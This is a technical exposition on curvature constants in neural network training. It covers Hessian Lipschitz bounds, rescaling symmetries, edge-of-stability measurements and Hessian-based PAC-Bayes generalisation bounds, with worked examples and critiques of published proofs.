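On the ball of radius R around zero, the two-weight loss has ρ = 3R and β = 1 + 3R²/2. A proof can use these values if training never leaves the ball, but this is awkward to show because the safe step size η depends on β, β depends on R, and R depends on how far the weights travel with that step size.

For the loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², a gradient step from w₁ = w₂ = 10 multiplies both weights by 1 − 99η. If η is above 2/99, about 0.02, the weights grow in magnitude, the next factor is larger, and training diverges. Near the minimum at w₁ = w₂ = 1, the top curvature is only 2, so any step size below 1 would be stable.

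A decreasing loss does not by itself bound the weights, because the loss is zero along the whole curve w₁w₂ = 1, which is unbounded. The proof also needs to control a second quantity, and D = w₁² − w₂² works here. A gradient step multiplies D by 1 − η²r², where r = w₁w₂ − 1, so |D| cannot grow while η|r| ≤ √2.

Suppose training starts at (3, 0), where D = 9 and the loss is ½. While the loss is at most ½ and |D| is at most 9, the product w₁w₂ lies between 0 and 2, so w₁² + w₂² = √(D² + 4w₁²w₂²) is at most √97, or about 9.85. In this region β is at most 15.8. If η is below 2/15.8, or about 0.126, the loss and |D| both decrease all along each step, so the weights stay in the region and the bound on β continues to hold. The true top eigenvalue is 9.1 at the start and at most 9.2 at the minimum that training reaches. Using the bound of 15.8 therefore makes the permitted step size about 1.7 times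 smaller than the curvature at those two points would allow.

Proofs for real networks need a substitute for D. *Early Stage Convergence and Global Convergence of Training Mildly Parameterized Neural Networks* (2022) bounds the Hessian only along the path of gradient descent, including the segments between consecutive weight vectors. Part of that bound is the squared length of the weight vector times the loss, so a falling loss can offset growing weights. Using one constant for a whole compact region is simpler, but Zhang, He and colleagues (2019) note in *Why gradient clipping accelerates training* that this constant can be very large, and the guaranteed convergence slows in proportion.

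### Rescaling the layers

The curve w₁w₂ = 1 is one case of a general symmetry. For any c > 0, ReLU(cz) equals c·ReLU(z), so multiplying one layer of a ReLU network by c and dividing the next layer by c leaves the function unchanged. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) shows how this rescaling changes the Hessian. Entries for two weights in the first layer are divided by c², entries for two weights in the second are multiplied by c², and entries that couple the layers stay the same. Third derivatives within the second layer are multiplied by c³, because each differentiation adds a factor of c.

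Any smooth minimum with a non-zero Hessian therefore has equivalent minima that are arbitrarily sharp. At least one diagonal entry of its Hessian is positive, and a suitable c makes that entry as large as desired. For deeper networks, Dinh and colleagues show that rescaling can enlarge many eigenvalues at once. If the Hessian has rank r and the smallest layer has n weights, at least r − n eigenvalues can be made to exceed any chosen level.

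In the two-weight network, the Hessian at the minimum (c, 1/c) has one non-zero eigenvalue, c² + 1/c². From c = 1 to c = 10, this eigenvalue rises from 2 to 100.01, and the norm of the third derivative rises from 4.2 to about 23. All these minima compute the same function, so no property of the function alone can bound β or ρ. A valid bound must contain the weights in a form that rescaling changes, as the constant G of Ju and colleagues does. Rescaling leaves G's product of spectral norms unchanged, but its factors 1/‖W_i‖² and Σ 1/‖W_h‖ together grow almost like c³ when one layer shrinks by a large factor c.

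The same symmetry makes the Hessian singular. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes that at a smooth stationary point the curvature is zero in the directions that rescale individual hidden units. With S weights and H hidden units that can be rescaled independently, the Hessian's rank is at most S − H. Among networks related by rescaling, an L2 penalty favours the one with the smallest weights. In the two-weight network the non-zero curvature at a minimum is w₁² + w₂², so the smallest-norm minimum is also the flattest.

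Rescaling cannot always improve *conditioning*, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. A large ratio slows gradient descent. *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (2026) observes that if both eigenvalues come from the same layer's block, rescaling multiplies them by the same factor, so the ratio does not change.

### Normalisation layers

Under weight normalisation, the derivatives grow without bound near zero instead of at infinity. The layer replaces a weight vector v with s·v/‖v‖ and trains the length s separately. Since f(cv) = f(v) for every c > 0, differentiating k times shows that the kth derivatives at distance r from the origin are 1/rᵏ times their values at distance 1 in the same direction.

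The function f = v₁/‖v‖, evaluated at v = (0, r), shows how fast this happens.

| r | Norm of the Hessian, 1/r² | Norm of the third derivative, 3/r³ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 3,000 |

The Hessian has a finite Lipschitz constant ρ only where ‖v‖ stays above some μ > 0. A straight segment between two vectors in this region can pass through zero, where the Taylor expansion fails. The Lipschitz bound still holds, because a path within the region can connect the two vectors and be at most π/2 times as long as the segment. So ρ is at most π/2 times the largest third derivative in the region.

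Plain gradient descent avoids the hole. Since f does not change along v, its gradient is perpendicular to v, so by Pythagoras a step turns ‖v‖² into ‖v‖² + η²‖∇f‖², and the length never decreases. A proof therefore gets a lower bound on ‖v‖ without having to assume one, but it still needs an upper bound on s and on the other layers. Weight decay removes the guarantee because it shrinks v slightly at every step.

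Transformers mostly normalise activations, not weights. RMSNorm, for example, divides a vector a of d activations by √(‖a‖²/d + ε), where the small constant ε prevents division by zero. The ε also keeps the derivatives bounded, but the bounds are very large. At a = 0, the third derivative in a single entry has size 3/(d·ε^{3/2}), which is three million for d = 1,000 and ε = 10⁻⁶. Activations in a working network stay far from zero, so a proof can get a much smaller constant from a lower bound on ‖a‖ than from ε.

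### Softmax attention

An attention head computes a query vector and a key vector for each token by multiplying the token's activations by two weight matrices. The softmax function turns the inner products of one query with all the keys into positive numbers that add up to 1. The head uses these numbers to average the value vectors, which come from a third weight matrix.

Softmax has bounded derivatives of every order, but in attention its inputs are products of trained weights. The smallest example has two tokens, with activations 1 and 0, and single weights q, k and v for the queries, keys and values. The scores for the first token are qk and 0, so its output is v·S(qk), where S is the sigmoid. The third derivative of this output in q is vk³S‴(qk), which is −vk³/8 at q = 0, or −125 for v = 1 and k = 10. On a ball of radius R, the third derivative reaches a magnitude of at least 0.04R⁴.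 The third derivative of the two-weight output w₁w₂ is zero everywhere.

A common remedy, QK-normalisation, normalises queries and keys so that their inner products stay bounded. Ramasinghe, Thalaiyasingam and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Curvature*, list it among the empirical controls that keep large transformers stable. It removes the growth in k from the constants but introduces a singularity at zero-length queries and keys, as weight normalisation does.

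### A curvature bound for cross-entropy

The curvature at a single weight vector can be bounded without restricting the weights to a region. Omae, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss*, derive such a bound for two-class networks with one hidden layer and a single output. They use the fact that the largest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix is at most m + s√(p − 1), where p is the number of eigenvalues, m is their mean and s is their standard deviation. The trace of the Hessian gives m, and m and the trace of the squared Hessian together give s. For sigmoid, tanh, softplus and GELU units, they write both traces as explicit formulas in the weights and the training data.

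The bound is exact when only one eigenvalue is non-zero. If r equal eigenvalues are non-zero and p is large, it overestimates them by a factor of about √r. Omae and colleagues found the bound close to the numerically computed top eigenvalue at 353 critical points, but this was an easy test because their networks had 13 weights, so √(p − 1) was only 3.5.

With N tanh or sigmoid units, the output weights contribute less than (N + 1)/4 per training example to the trace. The hidden weights' contribution can grow with the squared length of the output weight vector, just as it grew with w₂² in the smallest case. One term in the printed bound on this contribution uses the absolute value of the sum of the output weights, but it should use the sum of their absolute values. When the output weights are 1 and −1, the printed term is zero, but the curvature it is meant to bound may not be.

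The result gives a local value in place of β. It does not limit how fast the Hessian changes, so it yields no ρ.

### Smoothness that grows with the gradient

Zhang and colleagues keep a condition on all weights but let the curvature be large where the slope is steep. They call a function g (L₀, L₁)-smooth if, at every w,

‖∇²g(w)‖ ≤ L₀ + L₁‖∇g(w)‖.

Ordinary smoothness is the case L₁ = 0. The function w⁴ has no finite β, since its second derivative, 12w², is unbounded. But it satisfies the new condition with L₀ = 2 and L₁ = 3, because its slope, 4w³, grows faster than its second derivative. Zhang and colleagues show that every polynomial in one variable satisfies the condition for some L₀ and L₁.

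The condition explains why gradient clipping, which caps the length of each update, can help. With L₀ = L₁ = 1 and an initial loss 1 above the minimum, clipped gradient descent needs at most about 200,000 steps to reach a gradient of length 0.01, by their theorem. If gradients can be as long as 100,000 at weights whose loss is no higher than at the start, gradient descent with a fixed step size needs at least 9.9 million steps in the worst case. If the maximum gradient length is 1,000, the two bounds no longer show that clipping is faster.

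Zhang and colleagues estimated the local smoothness constant along the training path of a recurrent language model on the Penn Treebank, a standard text dataset, and plotted it against the gradient norm. The two rose together under the default settings, which include clipping and a large learning rate. They did not rise together in the default training of ResNet20, an image classifier, but a correlation appeared when clipping and a large learning rate were used. Zhang and colleagues suggest that clipping lets training cross rough regions that would otherwise make it diverge. The correlation therefore depends partly on the training method, and is weak evidence about the loss at weights that training does not visit.

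*Parameter-free Clipped Gradient Descent Meets Polyak* (2024) reports that later experiments found L₀ to be thousands of times smaller than β. (L₀,L₁)-smoothness is now a standard assumption in the theory of clipping. For example, *Convergence of Clipped SGD on Convex (L₀,L₁)-Smooth Functions* (2025) proves that, for convex functions with suitable clipping, L₁ adds only a separate term to the number of steps.

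Yet the two-weight network violates the condition. At (c, 1/c) the gradient is zero and the top eigenvalue is c² + 1/c², which has no upper bound, so no finite L₀ is large enough. Dinh and colleagues' result implies the same for every ReLU network that has a smooth minimum with a non-zero Hessian. Zhang and colleagues require the condition only at weights within distance 1 of a point whose loss is no higher than at the start, but in these networks that set still contains all the rescaled minima. An L2 penalty makes the set bounded, and an ordinary β then exists on it too, so the advantage the relaxed condition can offer there is a smaller constant.

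The second-order version applies the same idea to ρ. In the form that Agafonov and colleagues study, a step from w to a nearby v must satisfy

‖∇²g(w) − ∇²g(v)‖ ≤ (ρ₀ + ρ₁‖∇g(w)‖)‖w − v‖.

The function w⁴ satisfies this condition, because its third derivative, 24w, also grows more slowly than its slope. The two-weight network again violates it, because at (c, 1/c) the gradient is zero while the third derivative grows like 2.3c. The experiments of Zhang and colleagues do not directly support the condition, because they compared the gradient with the size of the curvature rather than with its rate of change.

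### Curvature along training runs

On a quadratic loss, each step of gradient descent with step size η multiplies the error in a direction of curvature λ by 1 − ηλ. The error stays bounded if λ is at most 2/η, and otherwise it oscillates with growing size. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues reported in 2021 that, in full-batch gradient descent, the top eigenvalue of the Hessian typically rises to near 2/η and stays there. The loss keeps falling over long periods, but not at every step. They named this regime the edge of stability. The section on training guarantees covers what holds the curvature near that level.

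A β measured along the path therefore reflects the chosen step size as much as the network. At the edge of stability, the top Hessian eigenvalue is near 200 for a run with η = 0.01 and near 2,000 for one with η = 0.001. Convergence proofs that require η < 2/β do not apply to these runs.

Transformers usually train with Adam, which rescales each weight's update by an estimate of the size of its recent gradients. The relevant matrix is then the preconditioned Hessian P^{−1/2}HP^{−1/2}, where the diagonal matrix P holds those estimates. With Adam's usual momentum setting of 0.9, its stability level is 38/η. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) derive the correction for weight decay in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature*. At η = 0.0003 the level is about 126,667, and a weight decay of 0.1 lowers it by only 1.9. The top eigenvalue of the ordinary Hessian follows a different rule,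 and *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) describes an optimiser-dependent correction term for it.

Each estimate of a large model's top Hessian eigenvalue takes a lot of computation, because it needs many products of the Hessian with a vector. Kalra and colleagues instead measure the critical sharpness, 2/η_c, where η_c is the smallest step size at which the next update would raise the loss. This takes only five or six evaluations of the loss. If the loss is quadratic along a gradient descent update, the critical sharpness is an average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, weighted by how much of the gradient lies along each eigenvector, so it cannot exceed the top eigenvalue.

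In GPT-style transformers, Kalra and colleagues found that the top preconditioned eigenvalue fell as the learning rate warmed up, stayed at the stability level while the rate was constant, and rose again when the rate decayed. Critical sharpness showed the same pattern at somewhat lower values. They also measured critical sharpness on the published checkpoints of OLMo-2, a language model with 7 billion weights. It dropped early in pre-training and rose from then on, as expected with a falling learning rate. Critical sharpness measures curvature only along the update direction, so the OLMo-2 results don't show how large the top eigenvalue was.

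Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, examining over 3,000 checkpoints from more than 100 pre-training runs of models with 43 to 787 million weights. At each checkpoint they replaced the loss on every batch with its quadratic expansion, added an L2 penalty just large enough to cancel the most negative curvature, and simulated training at a range of learning rates. In many cases the smallest learning rate that made the simulation diverge was close to the one actually used.

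Training was not always at the edge. In the smallest model, it was there for much of the run with batches of 512 or 1,024 sequences, but mostly not with batches of 256. After a large enough cut in the learning rate, training left the edge and did not return during the run. With a peak learning rate of 0.04, the rate in use was about ten times the critical rate, and the final loss was worse.

Cai and colleagues also found negative curvature throughout. After warm-up, the most negative eigenvalue was less than a tenth of the top one in absolute value. Even so, a quadratic model diverges along such a direction at any learning rate. For plain gradient descent at the edge of stability, a ratio of 0.1 means growth by a factor of 1.2 per step, or about 9,000 over 50 steps, but real training stayed stable.

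At larger scale, Ramasinghe and colleagues tracked the top preconditioned eigenvalue while training transformers with billions of weights. They started each estimate from the previous step's eigenvector and needed fewer than five Hessian-vector products per step. Surges in curvature coincided with spikes in the loss, occurred mostly during learning-rate warm-up, and were larger in deeper models. The full calculation is feasible for a small model. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) computed the true top eigenvalue at the pre-training checkpoints of Pythia-14m, a language model with 14 million weights, and found that an estimate based on perturbing the weights, which takes less computation, followed it closely.

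The rest of the spectrum affects the choice of norm. *Investigating the Overlooked Hessian Structure* reports that the Hessian eigenvalues of well-trained convolutional networks and language models follow a power law. If the kth eigenvalue is proportional to 1/k, for example, the Frobenius norm is about 1.28 times the spectral norm, far below the worst-case factor of √p. This describes the Hessian at one point, but the difference between two Hessians need not have the same structure.

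### Estimates of ρ itself

All these studies measured curvature, and ρ must be inferred from how it changes. The analysis of Ramasinghe and colleagues gives one route. They assume a Hessian-Lipschitz constant for all pairs of weight vectors, which the attention example rules out, but their argument compares only consecutive steps, so a constant on the segments between them would do. If γ is the gap between the two largest eigenvalues, the angle θ through which the top eigenvector turns in a step Δw satisfies

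sin θ ≤ (ρ/γ)‖Δw‖.

Conversely, a measured rotation θ gives the lower bound ρ ≥ γ sin θ/‖Δw‖. Starting from the previous eigenvector works, which suggests that the rotation per step is small, but without γ and ‖Δw‖ this does not give a numerical bound on ρ.

Critical sharpness can also be used to estimate how much the curvature changes along an update. Kalra and colleagues compare it with the directional sharpness, which they compute from the gradient and the Hessian at the current weights. The two are equal on a quadratic loss. If they differ by a small fraction e, a cubic expansion shows that the curvature along the update changes by a fraction of about 3e over a step of size η_c, so a 10% gap would mean a change of about 30%. In fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10, the two measures stayed close throughout training, so the third derivative along the update had little effect in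 those runs.

The change in the Hessian cannot be minor along the sharpest directions. Suppose plain gradient descent is at the edge of stability, where the learning rate is 2/λ and λ is the Hessian's top eigenvalue. If the learning rate then rises by 20%, the quadratic model's error grows by a factor of 1.4 per step, or about 20 million over 50 steps. For the true loss to stay bounded while the weights swing a distance d along the sharpest direction, the average curvature over the swing must be at least a sixth lower than λ. This requires ρ to be at least λ/(3d). With λ = 200 and swings of length 0.1, ρ would be at least 667.

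Each of these estimates is a lower bound, because an upper bound has to hold in every direction at every point of the region, and a finite set of measurements cannot check them all.

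## How the Hessian enters a PAC-Bayes generalisation bound

Random noise in the weights raises the loss only slightly if the loss is flat around them, so a PAC-Bayes argument can bound the generalisation gap in terms of curvature. In their work on noise stability, Zhang and colleagues derive a bound whose main term contains the trace of the loss Hessian. They use the assumption that the Hessian is Lipschitz both to express the effect of noise in terms of the trace and to relate the trace on the training data to the trace on new data.

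### The inequality

A PAC-Bayes bound compares two probability distributions over weight vectors. The analyst must fix the prior P before seeing the training data, but may choose the posterior Q afterwards. The divergence KL(Q‖P), the average of log(Q/P) over draws from Q, measures how far apart they are. Let L_Q and L̂_Q be the expected loss and the training loss, each averaged over weights drawn from Q. If the loss always lies between 0 and C, then for any λ between 0 and 1 fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ over the n training examples,

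L_Q ≤ L̂_Q/λ + C(KL(Q‖P) + log(1/δ)) / (2λ(1−λ)n).

Zhang and colleagues choose Q to be a Gaussian centred at the trained weights w, with the same variance σ² for every weight. The prior is a Gaussian with the same variance, centred at the starting weights w₀, which in fine-tuning are the pre-trained weights. The divergence is then ‖w − w₀‖²/(2σ²), so it is at most r²/(2σ²) if training moves the weights no further than r. With r = 1, this upper limit is 5,000 at σ = 0.01 and 50 at σ = 0.1. A larger σ lowers the divergence but raises the loss of the perturbed network, and the bound comes from balancing the two effects.

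The paper's appendix instead centres the prior at zero, which makes r a limit on the length of the whole weight vector. The proof is the same, but r is usually much larger.

### From noise to the trace

As the opening section showed, averaging over the noise adds σ²/2 times the Hessian trace to the loss, with a remainder that ρ controls. Let T be the trace of the Hessian of the expected loss at w, and T̂ the trace for the training loss. Then

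L_Q = L(w) + σ²T/2 + O(σ³) and L̂_Q = L̂(w) + σ²T̂/2 + O(σ³).

Substituting the two expansions into the PAC-Bayes inequality gives

L(w) ≤ L̂(w)/λ + (σ²/2)(T̂/λ − T) + C(r²/(2σ²) + log(1/δ)) / (2λ(1−λ)n) + O(σ³).

The trace appears twice with opposite signs. Zhang and colleagues prove that the training Hessian is close to the expected Hessian at every weight vector in the region, and their proof again requires ρ. T can therefore replace T̂, and the two trace terms then combine to ((1−λ)/λ)·σ²T/2, plus an error that shrinks as n grows.

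Comparing the two Hessians tightens a PAC-Bayes bound but is not required for one. If noise does not lower the expected loss on average, then L(w) ≤ L_Q, and only the training trace T̂ remains. With the best σ, the main term is then larger than with the comparison by a factor of 1/√(1−λ), which is 1.4 at λ = 0.5 and 3.2 at λ = 0.9.

### Choosing the variance

Let α be an upper limit on T. The two terms that depend on σ² are

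((1−λ)/(2λ))·ασ² + Cr²/(4λ(1−λ)nσ²).

Zhang and colleagues set σ² = (r/(1−λ))·√(C/(αn)). The two terms then come to 1/(2λ) and 1/(4λ) times √(Cαr²/n). Rounding their sum up from 3/(4λ) to 1/λ gives the theorem, with ε = (1−λ)/λ:

L(w) ≤ (1+ε)L̂(w) + (1+ε)√(Cαr²/n) + O(n^(−3/4) log(1/δ)).

The exact minimising variance is √2 times smaller, which lowers the factor 3/4 only to 0.71. In the theorem, C is the largest possible loss, r is the radius of the region that contains the weights, and α is the largest Hessian trace over all weights in the region and all possible examples.

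Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-34, an image classifier, on six datasets and reported the trace at the end of training for plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and for their noise-injection method. The table also gives the main term √(Cαr²/n), calculated with C = r = 1 and the reported trace as α. In each pair, the SGD value comes first.

| Dataset | Examples n | Hessian trace | Main term | Test accuracy (%) |
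|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 45,000 | 4,128 / 1,728 | 0.30 / 0.20 | 96.1 / 97.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 45,000 | 13,188 / 5,244 | 0.54 / 0.34 | 82.8 / 84.9 |
| Caltech-256 | 7,680 | 3,674 / 2,958 | 0.69 / 0.62 | 80.0 / 78.1 |
| Indoor scenes | 4,824 | 3,629 / 2,737 | 0.87 / 0.75 | 76.7 / 78.2 |
| Aircraft | 3,334 | 5,471 / 3,678 | 1.28 / 1.05 | 60.5 / 63.2 |
| Retina | 1,396 | 28,607 / 10,970 | 4.53 / 2.80 | 62.2 / 67.0 |

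These values illustrate the bound but are not guarantees, because ResNet-34 uses ReLU and its Hessian is therefore not Lipschitz. The main term is also proportional to r, and r = 1 was chosen only for convenience. If the weights moved a distance of 5, the CIFAR-10 values would be 1.5 and 1.0, which are useless as bounds on a loss that cannot exceed 1.

Keeping the factor 1 + ε close to 1 also causes a problem, because it requires λ close to 1, and the chosen variance grows like 1/(1−λ). The predicted rise in the loss under noise of that variance, σ²α/2, is the main term divided by 2(1−λ). For SGD on CIFAR-10 at λ = 0.9 this is 1.5, which is impossible for a loss between 0 and 1, so the quadratic expansion has failed. At λ = 0.5 the predicted rise is a more plausible 0.30, but 1 + ε is 2, so the training loss counts double and the two CIFAR-10 terms become 0.61 and 0.39.

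### An average in place of the maximum

The theorem defines α as a maximum, while the table reports an average trace at one set of trained weights. Because σ² is the variance of the prior, it must not depend on the training data. A maximum over the whole region meets this requirement because it is known before training, at least in principle. The appendix drops the maximum over weights and defines α at the trained weights, which makes σ² depend on the data.

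A standard remedy is to choose the variance from a list fixed in advance, as in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019). A list of 40 variances, each half the one before, spans a factor of more than 10¹¹. If the PAC-Bayes inequality is applied to each with failure probability δ/40, all 40 bounds hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ. This adds log 40 ≈ 3.7 to log(1/δ), which raises the bound by only 0.0002 at n = 45,000, λ = 0.5 and C = 1. The best variance in this range is within a factor of √2 of one on the list, and using the listed one instead raises the bound by at most 6%.

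With such a list, the analyst can choose σ² after training. The main term then contains the actual distance ‖w − w₀‖ and the trace T at the trained weights, averaged over the data distribution. The maximum affects only the smaller terms. An average trace can therefore be used in the bound, provided it is close to the average over new data.

### The layer-wise bound

Ju and colleagues derived a sharper-looking bound a year earlier. Let v_i be the change in layer i's weights during fine-tuning, written as a vector, and let H_i⁺ be that layer's block of the loss Hessian with its negative eigenvalues set to zero. Their theorem is

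L(w) ≤ (1+ε)L̂(w) + (1+ε)√(C/n)·Σ_i √𝓗_i + O(n^(−3/4)),

where 𝓗_i is the maximum of v_iᵀH_i⁺v_i over all possible examples. This bound contains the curvature along the direction in which training moved the weights, instead of the sum of the curvatures in all directions. The difference can be huge. If a layer has a million weights, its Hessian is the identity matrix and ‖v_i‖ = 1, then v_iᵀH_i⁺v_i is 1 but the trace is 1,000,000. The directional bound is a thousand times smaller.

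The improvement comes from the shape of the noise. Ju and colleagues let the noise in each layer have any covariance matrix Σ and choose the one that minimises the sum of the loss increase, proportional to Tr(ΣH), and the divergence, proportional to vᵀΣ⁻¹v. The best Σ is a multiple of vvᵀ, which has rank one. All the noise then lies on the line from the starting weights to the trained weights, and the other 999,999 directions add nothing to the sum. The published proof instead gives a multiple of H^(−1/2)vvᵀ. This matrix also has rank one, but it is not symmetric unless v is an eigenvector of H, so in general it is not a covariance matrix. The error is easy to fix, because vvᵀ leads to the same final expression.

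The serious problem is that the prior has the same covariance as the posterior. A prior concentrated on the line through the trained weights contains the direction that training took, which depends on the training data. Ju and colleagues argue that the minimisation gives a deterministic matrix that does not vary with the random training data. This would be true if v were fixed, but v is the difference between the trained weights and the starting weights, so it also depends on the training data.

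Using a list of candidate priors does not fix the argument, because a list containing a good approximation to every direction in p dimensions would need a number of entries exponential in p. The logarithm of that number would be of order p. With a million weights, 45,000 examples, λ = 0.5 and C = 1, the logarithm adds 44 times its ratio to p to the bound.

The theorem may still be true as stated. For a fixed network with weights in a bounded region, an ordinary covering argument shows that L(w) is at most (1+ε)L̂(w) plus a term of order p·log(n)/n. As n grows, the unspecified O(n^(−3/4)) term can absorb this term without using the Hessian. However, the proof does not establish that the sum of √𝓗_i controls the gap when a network has far more weights than examples, which is the case of interest.

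### Whether isotropic noise escapes the problem

Isotropic noise has the same variance in every direction, so the shape of its covariance does not depend on where training moved the weights. Ju and colleagues use it in their second theorem, which covers training with randomly flipped labels. Each layer has its own variance σ_i², and √𝓗_i becomes ‖v_i‖ times the square root of the largest absolute trace of that layer's Hessian block. Their formula for σ_i² still contains ‖v_i‖ and the trace at the trained weights, so as written it has the same defect. But only one number per layer depends on the data, so a list of candidate variances can cover it. With 50 layers and 40 candidates for each, the extra logarithmic term is 50 log 40 = 184, which adds about 0.008 to the bound under the same settings as before.

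The isotropic version therefore still holds, but it depends on the full trace again, and its trace term changes under the rescaling symmetry described earlier. For the two-weight network w₁w₂ at the minimum (c, 1/c), with the prior centred at zero, the trace times the squared distance is (c² + 1/c²)², which is 4 at c = 1 and about 10,000 at c = 10. The directional quantity vᵀHv is 4 at every c. *Normalized Flat Minima* (2019) uses a PAC-Bayes analysis to define a measure of flatness that rescaling does not change.

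Ju and colleagues thought that a bound using the whole Hessian, instead of one block per layer, would probably require a Lipschitz constant for the full matrix. The straight-line calculation given earlier supplies one, so smoothness is no obstacle, but the covariance problem would remain.

### Checking the expansion on real networks

For the ResNet test mentioned earlier, Ju and colleagues fine-tuned both networks on CIFAR-100. At each of eleven noise levels, from σ = 0.010 to 0.020, they added Gaussian noise to the weights 500 times and compared the average rise in the loss with the rise predicted from the Hessian trace. Their 3% figure is the sum of the squared errors over the noise levels divided by the sum of the squared rises. It corresponds to typical errors of about 9% for ResNet-18 and 14% for ResNet-50.

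Individual errors were larger. At σ = 0.010, the loss of ResNet-50 rose by 0.39, while the predicted rise was 1.24. The loss also grew faster with σ than a quadratic term predicts. Doubling σ from 0.010 to 0.020 should quadruple the rise, but the measured rise grew fivefold for ResNet-18 and thirteenfold for ResNet-50. At the top of the range, the noise had ruined both networks. Their losses had risen by 4.4 and 5.0, while guessing uniformly among 100 classes gives a loss of log 100 = 4.6.

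The lemma under test also omits the factor ½ in front of the trace. If the predictions omit it too, the true quadratic term is half the predicted size, and higher-order terms account for much of the measured rise at the larger noise levels. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with the factor included, on a two-layer network for handwritten digits, the language model BERT and a graph network, and again report an error within 3%. The trace predicts the size of the noise effect well in these networks, but the ResNet results give little support for the claim that a cubic remainder is negligible.

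### What the bound values mean

Ju and colleagues computed their bound for ResNet-50 on two image datasets and BERT on two text datasets. On the image datasets, they compared it with six earlier bounds, which ranged from 1.6 × 10⁶ to 2.7 × 10⁶⁹. The table also gives the cross-entropy loss of a classifier that guesses uniformly, and the value of Σ√𝓗_i/√n, which Ju and colleagues report separately without the factor √C.

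| Dataset | Classes | Bound | Loss from guessing | Sum without √C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 2.26 | 2.30 | 0.085 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 7.23 | 4.61 | 0.107 |
| MRPC | 2 | 3.83 | 0.69 | 0.142 |
| SST-2 | 2 | 9.71 | 0.69 | 0.027 |

The scale of the loss determines whether a bound of 2.26 is informative. For a loss between 0 and 1, any bound above 1 is empty. For cross-entropy, a classifier that picks the most probable class can make a mistake only when it gives the right class a probability of at most ½, so each mistake has a loss of at least log 2 ≈ 0.69. The error rate is therefore at most the expected loss divided by 0.69, and a bound on the expected loss above 0.69 guarantees nothing about accuracy. All four values are above 0.69, and only the CIFAR-10 value is lower than the loss from guessing, by a small margin.

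The last column would be informative if C were close to 1, but dividing the bound by that column gives ratios between 26 and 358. If the two sets of figures describe the same models and differ only by √C, then C lies between about 700 and 130,000, which is implausible for cross-entropy. The models probably differed, or other terms entered the calculation. The paper's formula for the bound includes the remainder term, but the remainder defined in the proof contains the cube of the product of all layer widths and could not be this small.

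The maximum in 𝓗_i is over the whole data distribution, which nobody can observe, so Ju and colleagues took it over the training and test data together. The result may explain the gap after the fact, but it is not a prediction from the training data alone, and anyone who has the labelled test set can measure the test loss directly.

The earlier bounds were calculated from the weights and the training data. One of them comes from *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* (2017), by Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro. It also adds noise to the weights, but limits the effect of that noise with the worst-case bound on output changes given earlier. The product of spectral norms in that bound is enormous for a network with 50 layers. Three of the earlier bounds also divide by a margin, the amount by which the right class must win. Ju and colleagues chose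 margins of 0.4 for CIFAR-10 and 0.01 for CIFAR-100, and this choice alone makes the CIFAR-100 values 40 times larger. Measured curvature clearly gives much smaller values than worst-case norms, but this does not show that the values are small enough to use or that the theorem behind them is sound.

### Training with noise

The bound is a reason to keep the trace and the distance r small during training. Zhang and colleagues first tried the obvious method, adding Gaussian noise to the weights before each gradient computation. This hardly helped, with test accuracy on the aircraft images at 60.4% compared with 59.8% for plain SGD.

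Their explanation is that a single noise vector U changes the loss mostly through the gradient term U·∇f. This term averages to zero over many draws, but it can hide the much smaller curvature term in any one draw. Their method, noise stability optimisation, evaluates the gradient at both w + U and w − U and averages the two. The first-order terms cancel exactly, and the curvature terms add. Each step takes two gradient evaluations, twice as many as SGD. Accuracy on the aircraft images rose to 62.3%. With computation held equal, the paired noise outperformed two independent noise vectors by 3.6% on average over the datasets.

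The method also worked on language models. For GPT-2 fine-tuned on CommonsenseQA, it reduced the trace from 372 with SGD to 208 and raised accuracy from 27.7% to 39.2%.

Ju and colleagues limit the distance r instead. After each gradient step, their algorithm projects each layer back into a ball around its pre-trained weights. It also reweights the loss to correct for wrong training labels. On a clip-art dataset with 41% wrong labels, the distance limit alone gave 82.8% accuracy, reweighting alone 78.0%, and the two together 83.3%. Most of the gain came from the distance limit, which a bound based on distance alone would also justify.

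### Other PAC-Bayes bounds with a notion of flatness

In 2018, Wang, Keskar, Xiong and Socher proved a PAC-Bayes bound that depends on the Hessian, the Hessian's Lipschitz constant near the trained weights, and the size of the weights. Stating the Lipschitz constant explicitly is more informative than absorbing it into an O(σ³) term, because it shows that the noise must be smaller when the Hessian changes rapidly.

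*Information-Theoretic Local Minima Characterization and Regularization* (2019) derives a PAC-Bayes bound for a different flatness measure. It assumes that the loss is nearly quadratic around its minimum, on the grounds that the loss has three derivatives and the minimum is unique in the region. In ReLU networks the minimum is not unique, because weights can be rescaled between layers without changing the loss.

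Two other approaches avoid second derivatives. *Fast-rate PAC-Bayes Generalization Bounds via Shifted Rademacher Processes* (2019) measures flatness through the losses. A posterior is completely flat if all networks drawn from it agree on every training example. With zero–one loss, the flatness term for such a posterior is h² times the training error, where h is a free parameter, so at 5% training error and h = 0.1 it is 0.0005. More recently, Haddouche and colleagues combined PAC-Bayes bounds with Poincaré and log-Sobolev inequalities, which use a function's average squared gradient to limit how much it varies under noise. For Gaussian noise of variance σ², the variance of g is at most σ² times the average of ‖∇g‖². Gradients are easier to control than a Hessian and its rate of change.

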